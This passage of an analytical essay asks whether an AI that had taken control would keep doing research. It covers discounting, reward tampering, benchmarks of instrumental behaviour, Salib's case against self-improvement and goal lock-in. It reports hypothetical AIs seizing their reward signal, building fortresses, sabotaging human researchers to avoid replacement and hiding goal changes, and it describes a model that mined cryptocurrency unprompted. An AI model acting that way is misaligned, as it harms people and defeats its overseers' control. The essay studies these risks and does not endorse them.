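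The mathematical results on keeping options open also cover satisficers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an example with three outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, two of them grouped together and the third alone. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. Averaged over every way of assigning the values, it picks from the larger group two times in three, as often as an agent that always takes the best outcome. So satisficing does not remove the tendency towards larger sets of options. But the result comes from counting outcomes, and it gives no reason to think a satisficer would work hard at research once it had enough.

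The wording of a limited goal can matter as much as the decision rule. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips can finish, but one with the goal of keeping 32 paperclips in existence forever has to protect them from rust and eventually from the death of the Sun.

### The best state of one place

An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to defend the planet and to build computers that plan how to run it. Bostrom suggests backup systems and ever stronger protection around the planet. If probes required few resources, even a marginal improvement in safety would make sending them worthwhile.

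These uses probably differ in how much research they support. The AI might find the best way to arrange one planet, if there is one. But it could never be sure that it had thought of every threat, so it would always have a reason to study the sky and test its defences, although the expected gains would shrink, as they do for the 32 paperclips.

Bostrom's argument depends on the AI already having probes that take few resources to build. He accepts that an agent without them may not find it worthwhile to invest in acquiring more resources, and that a late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach. An AI whose goal is confined to one place therefore has a good reason to develop the first probe if it expects to succeed. Distance also weakens the case for expansion, because matter from a million light-years away would take at least a million years to arrive and could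 not help against any earlier threat.

### Results soon

An agent that discounts the future, meaning that it counts a benefit for less the later it comes, might lose interest in expansion. An AI spreading outwards no faster than light gains territory at a rate that grows roughly with the square of the time since launch, but exponential discounting shrinks the value of later gains much faster than that.

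Bostrom replies that discounting shrinks future costs too. Suppose the AI launches a probe *T* years from now. The launch uses up *c* units of resources and brings in *r* units *k* years later. If *d* is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it comes a year later, the probe's value today is:

**dᵀ × (dᵏ × r − c)**

The delay *T* affects only the first factor, which is always positive, so it makes the plan matter less today but can't turn a good plan into a bad one. If a probe is worth launching now, an equally good one will be worth launching in 100 million years. The same applies to laboratories, so discounting alone would not make an AI gradually stop doing research.

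But discounting can stop a project from ever being worthwhile, because the benefit comes *k* years after the resources are used. The table shows the effect for some invented projects that each use one unit of resources at the start.

| Project | Payoff in units | Wait | Highest annual discount rate at which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster software | 1.5 | 1 year | 50% |
| A better alloy | 3 | 10 years | 11.6% |
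| A new branch of physics | 10 | 50 years | 4.7% |
| A probe to a distant star | 1,000,000 | 1,000 years | 1.4% |

An AI with a discount rate of 10% would keep improving its software and alloys for as long as improvements remained, but would never pursue the physics research or the interstellar probe. It would do some research and almost no interstellar expansion, the reverse of the civilization that copies a single probe design across the galaxy. It might also let its factories decay if the benefits of repairs took too long to arrive.

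*Prediction* argues, in reply to a comment about discounting, that the visible universe is so much bigger than the Earth that even a high discount rate would justify waiting, at least for a while. With exponential discounting, that holds only for short waits. At 1% a year, a prize 10⁵⁰ times as large as what the AI could have today is worth less than today's prize if it comes more than about 11,600 years later. Crossing the Milky Way would take much longer than that, since even light takes roughly 100,000 years.

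### Its own reward

In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring more of them. A system that came to value the reward itself might wirehead, which means seizing control of its reward signal instead of achieving what its designers wanted the signal to measure. People often picture the result as an inert machine that sets its reward to the maximum and then does nothing, which would end research, expansion and maintenance.

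Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied idealized agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If the box exists with probability *P*, an agent that tries to use it gets an average reward of at least *P*. An agent that ignores it gets at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), where *r* is the average reward it would expect if the box existed but it didn't use it. A reward-seeking agent will therefore try to use the box once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*), which is two in three if *r* is half the maximum reward.

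Ring and Orseau compare this with drug use, but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason. It can rewrite only the reward and leave its other inputs alone, so it still sees the world accurately. They then let the environment change the agent's program as well. In a simplified case, they argue, the reward-seeker's best strategy becomes the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its own program intact. The reward-seeker can give itself the maximum reward as long as its program is intact, so it has nothing else to aim for.

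In a 2022 paper, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that such an agent would be extremely active. The popular version, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describes a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an AI, which receives it as its reward. The AI can't tell at first whether its reward depends on the box or on what the camera sees, so it does an experiment by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Once it learns that the reward depends on what the camera sees, it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little further, so the AI would want to use all the energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera.

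The inert wireheader and the fortress builder have the same kind of goal but care about reward over different time spans. An agent that cares only about its next reward has nothing to protect after it takes over its reward signal. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses building such "myopic" agents as a possible safeguard. An agent that counts rewards a thousand years ahead has reason to study anything that could threaten the signal in that time. Its research would probably be narrow, with plenty of astronomy and materials science but little work on subjects unrelated to such threats. Like the AI with 32 paperclips, it is almost certain of success and keeps working to remove the remaining doubt, so a small penalty for acting might stop it too.

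Two of Ring and Orseau's other agents come closer to being inert. One tries to reach a particular goal, as judged by its observations, and the other tries to predict its observations correctly. Both can satisfy their goals with the delusion box only by replacing their real observations with made-up ones, so they can no longer see the world. The prediction agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information about the world to survive but has to make prediction errors to learn anything new.

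The exception is an agent that wants knowledge. It scores well by ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and a signal it has written itself rules out very few, so it has reason to keep studying the real world. Of the goals in Ring and Orseau's paper, this one is most likely to keep research going. But such an agent seeks out whatever it can't predict, so it might study random static instead of physics. Schmidhuber's compression reward, which gives nothing for noise, would avoid that problem.

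*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, though Ring and Orseau stated them formally. It describes the knowledge-seeker as a very specialized design and looks for ways to prevent self-delusion in a wider variety of agents. If those methods work, an AI with a goal about the outside world would not have to become a wireheader, and the earlier parts of the table would apply to it.

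### Things staying as they are, or coming to an end

An AI might want to keep its planet exactly as it was on a certain date. Most of its work would be maintenance, but it would eventually need new methods because the Sun is slowly getting brighter, and it would have to shade the planet or move it. Whether it expanded would depend on what it counted as a change. It could take other stars apart to protect the planet if that was all it cared about, but if it wanted the whole universe left alone, it would count every new machine as a small failure.

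Ring and Orseau's survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its own program intact, is a simple model of an AI with a preservation goal. It benefits from exploring as long as exploring is safe. But once it thinks it likely enough that a certain action would delete its program for one step and then restore it, it will never try that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent would never find out. An AI whose goal is preservation might therefore stop research well before it has learned everything useful, because it judges the experiments too dangerous.

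An AI whose final goal was to be shut down would normally have no reason to displace people, since they could switch it off. It might do so if they kept switching it back on. In that case, it would do whatever research it needed to make a restart impossible, and then stop. It wouldn't re-check its work forever, because that would mean never shutting down.

### What training is likely to produce

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals like these into them, and it is hard to tell afterwards what goals have resulted, if any. Drawing on earlier work, Growiec and Prettner expect models trained with human feedback on many different tasks to become capable, forward-looking agents that maximize reward by any means. A civilization run by such an agent would mainly study threats to its reward.

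The *Hear This Idea* interview also covers the objection that a trained system may not aim for reward. Training uses reward to adjust behaviour, and the system may end up pursuing aims that earned reward in training rather than reward itself. The usual comparison is with human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants, though few people make that their goal in life.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a reason to think knowledge could be among those aims. They argue that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else, and they give a simple example in which even slight mixing leads to severe misalignment. People reward AI systems for research mostly because the results are useful, but a system trained this way might come to want the results for their own sake and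 keep producing them with nobody left to use them.

Tests of current models provide only indirect evidence on this question. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, and introduced a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. It has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model is organizing a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model must describe what it would do, including any steps that people might not immediately notice.

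In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released versions from many stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour answers that evaluators preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it earned reward when its answers passed automatic checks, such as tests of whether its mathematics or code was correct. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

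| Stage of training | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate fell from the first stage to the last, but it should have kept rising if reinforcement learning always strengthened instrumental goals. The fall was statistically significant, although the paper gives the p-value of the main test as 0.015 in one place and 0.009 in another. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct mathematics or code gives a model little incentive to acquire resources or protect itself. Such tasks are also limited,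 since each one ends with an answer. Nobody has shown that a model learns its goals from these tasks, but one that did might be more like the AI with 32 paperclips than the one that always wants more.

The early peak is less certain than the final drop. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of those from the final version but only 55% of those from step 200, which is close to chance. The wording of the prompts, such as an openly harmful tone, explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Removing one pattern linked to harmful wording left the average at every stage unchanged to three decimal places, perhaps because the method couldn't have shifted the averages. The experiment cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so a model trained to reason at length may not have reached its answer in some of them.

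A model with a low score may still have instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a drop in written reasoning about how to appear aligned could mean that the model does less of this reasoning, or only that it writes less of it down.

Evidence from models acting with real tools is more direct but mostly anecdotal. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a forum post, quotes developers whose model began network tunnelling and cryptocurrency mining during reinforcement learning without being prompted to do either. The developers called this an instrumental side effect of the training. If they are right, the model was acquiring resources, which is closer to expansion than to research.

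None of the six groups in InstrumentalEval concerns research. *MISR* (2024) came closer with two tests of what it calls knowledge seeking. In the first, an agent searches a Linux computer for answers to particular questions. In the second, it explores the computer freely, knowing that questions will follow. Both measure how well an agent gathers information when somebody asks it to. To test whether an agent wants knowledge, an experimenter would have to give it access to the computer with no questions to answer and see whether it explored.

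## Whether protecting its goals would make an AI stop improving itself

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes both cognitive enhancement and goal preservation. Enhancement is on the list because an AI that makes paperclips could expect to make more of them if it became more intelligent. But the more intelligent version might aim to make staples instead, and it would use its extra ability for that. Enhancement and goal preservation therefore conflict whenever an AI can't tell how a redesign would affect its aims, and the convergence thesis doesn't establish which would take priority.

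Gallow found that agents with random desires are biased towards keeping their present desires but not towards cognitive enhancement, which suggests that an AI would be cautious about improving itself. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost anything an AI might want. They accept that today's systems can't improve themselves at will, because they understand their own workings no better than we understand our neurons.

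An AI that wants to improve itself safely has to solve successor alignment, which elifland and niplav define in the AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Successor alignment* as the problem of building more capable successors that are aligned to the AI itself. An AI that couldn't solve this problem, and wouldn't risk building a misaligned successor, would stop improving itself, so any research that only a more capable AI could do would never happen.

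### Why an improved AI could threaten its original

The law professor Peter Salib has made the most detailed case that AIs would avoid improving themselves. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) argues that an improved AI threatens its original in the same way that a superhuman AI threatens people. Salib accepts the usual argument for the threat to people, which combines the orthogonality and convergence theses with the claim that alignment is hard. That argument does not require the weaker party to be human.

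In his example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel AI begins taking apart the hardware its creator runs on. The creator tries to disable it, but the steel AI can't collect steel if it is switched off, so it destroys the creator.

Salib thinks an AI that tries to protect its goal by giving its successor an exact copy could make things worse. If the first AI counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the successor will also count only its own. The two will then compete for metal, and the successor is better at competing. Salib expects trained AIs to have self-referring goals like this by default, because a system learns very little from rewards for what others do.

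The first AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared score, so that neither could gain at the other's expense. Salib replies that a trained system may care less about its score than about something that accompanied reward in training, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralization. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might have come to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. Its successor, trained on the same score, might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The first AI would regard this as a disaster, even with more paperclips than ever, because they would no longer be made by bending metal.

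Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The experiment shows that goal misgeneralization happens in a small system, but not how often it would happen when a very capable AI trained its own successor and was watching for the problem.

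An AI that knew it valued bending would still have trouble passing that value on. Developers write the scoring function as readable code, but whatever goals a network learns are spread across billions of parameters. The AI would have to find and interpret its goals before it could copy them into a different network. Salib notes that this problem applies to current machine learning but not to every possible AI.

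### Three abilities and a plateau

Salib thinks an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align a successor.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating for people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
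| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He considers the third order by far the most likely, because the harder abilities seem to include the easier ones. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better agent might pursue them in unexpected ways. That is nearly everything it needs to see the danger, but to improve itself it must also master machine learning. Alignment comes last because there are many more ways to build a powerful AI than to build one that is also aligned, so an AI looking for a way to build an aligned one will probably first find a way to build one that isn't.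 People fit this pattern too. Most can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance machine learning, and none has solved alignment.

Salib therefore predicts that once AIs can do cognitive work about as well as an average person, progress in their abilities will level off until somebody solves alignment, "at least if the AIs have any say". Forecasters usually expect progress to speed up at that point.

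The weakest step is probably the claim that deliberate improvement requires an understanding of the risk. An AI with plenty of computing power could try thousands of random changes to its own program and keep whatever scored best, with little understanding of what it was doing. Salib replies that improvement by accident is less reliable than directed research. That is true, but one lucky gain could make the next one easier to find.

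One cautious AI would achieve little if another went ahead, so Salib also argues that AIs could refuse together. They might show each other their code, or predict what an identical copy would do by considering what they would do themselves. There might also be only a handful of them, which would make coordination easier. They could even sabotage human researchers by corrupting data or damaging hardware. One motive would be that people tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. He adds that the situation may be closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt than to a true arms race. In a stag hunt, each side is content to hold back if it expects the others to do so, while in an arms race each side does better by building regardless of what the others do.

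The proposal to share code fits badly with the rest of the argument, because if an AI can't read its own goals in its parameters well enough to copy them, it will struggle to read a rival's plans. Salib acknowledges that this might be hard.

### An earlier model in which research continues

Salib names one academic predecessor, the economist Joshua Gans, whose *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an economy in which stronger agents can take everything that weaker agents hold. A paperclip AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power as fast as possible requires an AI whose goal is power.

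In a model Gans built to show an AI restraining itself, the paperclip AI never switches on the power specialist. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use everything it seized to gain more power, leaving the paperclip AI nothing to make paperclips from. The paperclip AI does switch on research specialists, because they have no strength of their own and it can always withhold their resources. It therefore restrains its pursuit of power but continues its research.

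In a simpler version without specialists, he also works out how much the AI would invest in technology. If it spends θ units of resources on technology, it can extract *r*(θ) units in total, and it uses the difference for paperclips. It keeps spending until an extra unit spent lets it extract only one extra unit. For example, if *r*(θ) = 20√θ, the AI stops at 100 units, which lets it extract 200 and leaves 100 for paperclips.

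Salib considers two of Gans's assumptions highly debatable: that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialize in gaining power, and that it can't align them. Gans concedes much of this. He says the danger to people would return if a single AI could learn and still hold itself to its original goals, and he doesn't claim to know whether one could. Gans's result about power also matters less after a takeover, when the AI already controls the resources, though his reason for expecting research would still apply.

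### The Löbian obstacle

An AI written as readable code, with its goal stated explicitly, might avoid Salib's problem but could face a different one, as Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve the next ones in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

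Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe for its goal, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The AI can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of actions that the AI would not. The AI needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong wiki entry, describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

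If the successor reasons in the same logical system as the AI, the AI has to prove that its own system can be relied on. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Write S for any statement. In a system that can handle basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem says:

**If the system proves "if I can prove S, then S is true", it also proves S.**

A system that could prove this about every S would prove every S, including "0 = 1". So a consistent AI can't prove that a successor that reasons as strongly as it does will never go wrong. It can often prove this about a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor could prove it only about one weaker still, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last.

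However, the AI would have the same difficulty trusting itself tomorrow, running the same program on the same hardware, as it would trusting a smarter successor. This suggests that the problem is the demand for proof, since an agent that insisted on proof would be in trouble even if it never changed.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, an observation they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They then sketch proofs that some of these agents would not prefer to rewrite themselves. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would be in.

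In the first proof, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation. It has no reason to rewrite itself later, because it could have chosen the same behaviour in that calculation. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since a real agent has to do new thinking when something happens. The second proof lets the agent decide case by case, but it depends on what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They present this work as preliminary. It removes the logical obstacle to trusting a successor but doesn't give an AI a practical way to check one.

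### How much risk would be worth taking

An AI that reasons with probabilities doesn't need certainty. Suppose its successor would make *g* times as many paperclips if it kept the goal, and none if it lost the goal. If *p* is the chance that it keeps the goal, building it is better than never building it when:

**p × g > 1**

If the successor would double production, the AI should accept any chance above 50% that the successor will keep its goals. If the successor would add only 5%, the AI should require a chance above 95%. An AI already close to the best possible technology would have little to gain, so it would be very cautious.

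This is a problem for Salib's plateau. An AI of average human ability might expect a superintelligent successor to make a million times as many paperclips as it could. A one in a million chance that the successor would keep the goal would then be enough to justify building it. If the AI also expected people to delete it soon, even a successor that only roughly shared its values might seem worth building.

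But the AI can also wait, which supports Salib's argument. Suppose it thinks that studying alignment first would cut the risk of losing its goal from 10% to 1%, and that each year of waiting would put a billionth of the available matter out of reach. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the study took 95 million years. A patient AI with no rivals would therefore pause its self-improvement and spend that time on research into minds, which would be some of the hardest science it ever did.

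Salib thinks such a pause could be very long or indefinite, since the AI has to solve alignment with the abilities it already has. But an AI that had displaced humanity would have a planet's resources and nobody to interrupt it, so it would probably solve alignment eventually, unless doing so is impossible or far beyond its abilities. If alignment is impossible, the AI would have to either risk its goals by improving itself or accept a permanent limit on its intelligence.

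A misaligned AI might also find it easier than we do to pass its goal on to a successor, because "as many paperclips as possible" is a much shorter goal than anything that captures what people care about. If so, the AIs with the least humane goals would improve themselves first. However, much of the difficulty with trained networks is getting them to adopt any chosen goal at all, and in Salib's example of bending and casting, things go wrong even with a goal as simple as paperclips. A short goal would help most if the AI could write its successor as an explicit program. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI produced by today's methods might work out how to build one that is much easier to understand.

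Whether an AI can safely wait to improve itself also depends on its rivals, because a less cautious AI could overtake it. For now, people decide when to build the next model, and developers already use existing models to help make new ones, whatever those models might prefer. Salib recognizes that people could push AI to superhuman levels without any AI choosing to improve itself. The plateau would then begin later, at the level AI had reached when it first took control of its own development.

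### Improvements that leave the goal alone

An AI could also become much more capable without changing the program that contains its goals. A faster processor running the same program gives the same answers sooner, and the AI could compare the old and new processors' outputs before switching. Salib accepts that this kind of improvement is relatively low-risk. He points out that it might require a chip factory, which people could notice, but this would not matter once people had lost control.

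He also replies that speed alone might change what an AI wants. A human mind copied onto a computer and run at enormous speed would find the outside world almost frozen, and would probably develop different interests from the original person. This worry is reasonable for a mind that keeps learning from its experience, but less so for an AI that starts each task from the same stored state.

Copying is riskier. If each of a million copies cared only about its own paperclips, the copies would compete with one another, and Salib observes that large organizations often behave in ways that none of their members intended. An AI could reduce the danger by erasing each copy once its task was done and preventing copies from copying themselves. It could also build narrow tools, such as a program that predicts the strength of alloys and has no goals that could be wrong.

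Backups would give an AI only limited protection against changes to its goals. If an upgrade changed those goals, the new version would not want anyone to restore the old one, and it might hide the change. A backup is useful only if an unaltered copy keeps control of the experiment, for example by testing the new version on an isolated computer. Even then, a much more capable version might behave well until the test ended.

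### How much science needs no smarter successor

Physics has advanced greatly since Galileo's time, though human brains have hardly changed. The progress came from better instruments and mathematics, written records, and many more researchers. An AI that refused to make itself cleverer could use all of these. If it ran a million copies of an expert researcher at ten times human speed, it would do ten million researcher-years of work every year.

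Some discoveries may be out of reach for an AI that never builds a more capable successor, however long it works. A million chimpanzees would never find calculus, and some ideas may be as far beyond us as calculus is beyond them. Nobody knows how much of science is like this. But an AI that could take over from humanity would presumably be at least as capable as the people who built modern science, and there is no sign that minds like theirs have run out of things to discover. Refusing to build a successor would slow the AI's research and perhaps close off some subjects, but it would not be a reason to stop doing research.

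Learning can be self-modification, though. In a neural network, the same parameters hold what the system knows and whatever goals it has, so training it on new results could also shift its goals. Salib counts retraining on new data as one way an AI could become a different agent. A cautious AI could avoid this by freezing its network and writing down its discoveries. Each new copy would start with the original goals and then read whatever it needed.

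### Fixed goals with growing knowledge

This arrangement would be a form of lock-in, a state in which the goals that govern a civilization are fixed for a very long time. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. They argue that AGI could perfectly preserve detailed statements of many kinds of goals, and could run institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

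Human institutions can't do this, because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently. A digital system can make exact copies and use error correction to keep them exact. The simplest method is to store several copies and regularly reset each bit to the value most copies hold. Suppose the AI does this once a year, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. With three copies, an error survives only if at least two copies of the same bit flip in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. The table gives the results for a file of a trillion bits.

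| Copies | Errors that survive the yearly check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million a year |
| 3 | 3 a year |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion years |
| 9 | 1 in 8 quadrillion years |

Practical codes achieve the same protection with less storage. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but an asteroid could destroy all nine if they were in the same building. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose keeping the copies far apart. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent agent could interrupt such an institution.

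Error correction can preserve an AI's stored goal perfectly, but it doesn't ensure that a successor will pursue that goal. The successor could understand the goal fully and still want something else. But an AI that distrusts successors doesn't need to build one. It can store its whole program and run exact copies for as long as it has power and working hardware. The AIs with the most reason to fear improvement could therefore lock in their goals most easily.

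An AI-controlled civilization can keep its goals fixed while its knowledge grows. An institution that has to survive for a billion years will need to learn about threats it didn't foresee. Locking in the AI's goals would stop research only if those goals forbade it, or if the AI judged some discovery too dangerous to its own control.

An AI could also learn that its goal refers to something that doesn't exist. For example, an eighteenth-century AI might have had the goal of storing as much phlogiston as possible, because chemists once thought this substance escaped from things as they burned. After discovering oxygen, the AI would still have the same goal, but there would be no phlogiston to store. It might look for the nearest real equivalent, and different copies of the AI might choose different ones. An AI that foresaw this problem could avoid fundamental physics, or it could keep a copy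 of its original version to decide what its goal should now mean.

The case for lock-in is still fairly speculative. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* lists it among the weakest parts of the blog's argument that this century could shape the very long-run future, and describes the blog's earlier treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy". The storage calculation is solid, but it is much harder to say whether an institution made up of many capable agents would stay intact for as long as its files.

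### Whether a rational agent has to protect its goals

The conflict assumes that an AI would have reason to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. The usual argument is that an AI which wants paperclips should go on wanting them, since otherwise it will make fewer. Southan and colleagues reply that an AI which abandons this goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has. It worked towards paperclips while it wanted them, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. Similarly, someone who no longer wants to be a pianist isn't irrational to stop practising.

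But a person who still wants to be a pianist would normally refuse a pill that removes the desire. A reply under the forum post announcing *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* makes essentially this point about AI. It suggests that AIs may judge the future by the values they have now, and it expresses this as maximizing:

**E[Σ Vₜ₀(sₜ)]**

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, and Vₜ₀ is how good the AI judges that state to be by the values it holds when it decides. An AI like this would count a future full of staples as a failure, even though its later self would rate that future highly. The reply gives three reasons to expect such AIs: people are roughly like this, nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't like this, and current systems already seem to be somewhat like this.

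Another reader of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thought the dispute was largely about wording. If an AI cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, it will resist becoming an agent that doesn't care, whether or not we call this a requirement of rationality.

These replies seem strong for self-improvement. Designing and training a successor takes time, and meanwhile the AI still wants paperclips and can see that the project may lead to fewer of them. The timing argument fits better when a goal lapses, since there may be no earlier moment at which the agent chose badly. Still, the argument shows that goal preservation doesn't follow from rationality as easily as people often assume. An AI that evaluated each moment only by the goals it had at that moment would have no reason to refuse an improvement, but it could also lose, without resisting, any goal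 that kept its research going.

An AI with several final goals might even choose to give one up. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which examines arguments that AIs would resist being switched off, points out that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals as a whole. Suppose an AI values paperclips and new discoveries equally, and now gets 50 units of value from each. If a redesign would triple its paperclip production but remove its interest in discovery, the AI would accept, because it would expect 150 units instead of 100. Afterward, it would do research only when it expected the results to help it make more paperclips.

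## One AI in control or many competing AIs

An AI can put off risky research for millions of years only if nobody overtakes it in the meantime. A single AI in control could wait that long, or skip some kinds of research altogether.

### Why an AI with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped

The table gives an example for each of Bostrom's five reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. The example of easily made weapons is his, and the others are invented.

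| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI foresees no use for the technology | With no people left to treat, a paperclip AI has no use for cancer drugs |
| The technology would take more resources than the AI thinks it is worth, perhaps because the AI discounts the future heavily | A particle accelerator the size of the Moon's orbit might improve an alloy by one part in a trillion, and only after centuries of construction |
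| One of the AI's final goals rules out the research | An AI that wants the ocean floor to stay as it is will not develop deep-sea mining |
| The technology could threaten the AI's stability, or make a collapse worse | A world government avoids weapons of mass destruction that are easy to produce, in case it falls apart and its successors use them |
| The AI has made a binding commitment | To persuade a rival to surrender, an AI promised never to build self-copying weapons, and the promise still binds it after the rival has gone |

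As Bostrom notes, a singleton would also have no arms race. Countries build stealth aircraft because other countries have radar. An AI with no enemies needs neither, so it could use the computers that would have designed them to design better furnaces.

Most of these reasons rule out only particular technologies, so they are compatible with Bostrom's expectation that a singleton would perfect the technologies that help it shape the world. An AI that gives up cancer drugs and deep-sea mining still has reason to study metals, energy and spacecraft. The reason about cost applies to every project, so it could lead the AI to end research entirely, but only after it had made the discoveries that were easy or especially valuable.

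The stability argument is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's expectation, because a technology that helps a singleton shape the world could also help part of it break away. If the singleton settled a star 50 light-years from home, it would wait a century for a reply to any message, and the colony could build a fleet in that time. An AI that distrusted its own copies might therefore avoid von Neumann probes, and perhaps any machine that lets a small group manufacture whatever it likes. Bostrom's expectation is most plausible if the singleton is confident that its parts will stay loyal.

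Even an AI that controlled its whole civilization couldn't be sure it had no rivals elsewhere in the universe. Bostrom says this uncertainty complicates the usual instrumental reasons in ways we do not yet fully understand. An AI worried about distant rivals might develop better weapons or avoid any large project that could reveal its location.

### How rivalry could make research a condition of survival

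Suppose a paperclip AI shares a planet with an AI that makes staples. The paperclip AI has good factories and would rather stop doing research. But if the staple AI invents a better mining robot, it will reach the remaining iron first, and if it invents a better weapon, it may take the factories too. The paperclip AI therefore has to continue its research, even if neither AI is curious and both would prefer to put all their resources into production.

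This argument assumes that the AIs can see the danger, but competition could keep research going even if they can't. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection doesn't depend on biology, only on three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three. Designers will adapt them to different tasks, new systems will copy or learn from old ones, and those that are more useful or harder to remove will spread faster. He is mainly concerned with how such AIs would treat people, but the same conditions could favour AIs that do research.

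He cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population. Here the trait, *z*, is the share of its resources that an AI spends on research, and *w* is the factor by which the AI and its copies and successors grow in a year:

**Change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] ÷ average w**

Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if the AIs that spend more on research also grow faster. The second term, E(*w* × Δ*z*), is the average change AIs make to their own spending, weighted toward the faster-growing ones.

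Suppose half the planet's resources belong to AIs that do no research and grow by 2% a year, and the other half to AIs that spend 10% on research and grow by 3% a year after that spending. The average share spent on research starts at 5%. Selection raises it by about 0.024 percentage points in the first year, without any AI deciding to do more research. If a research AI began with a thousandth of the planet's resources and the other AIs did no research, it would hold half the resources after about 700 years.

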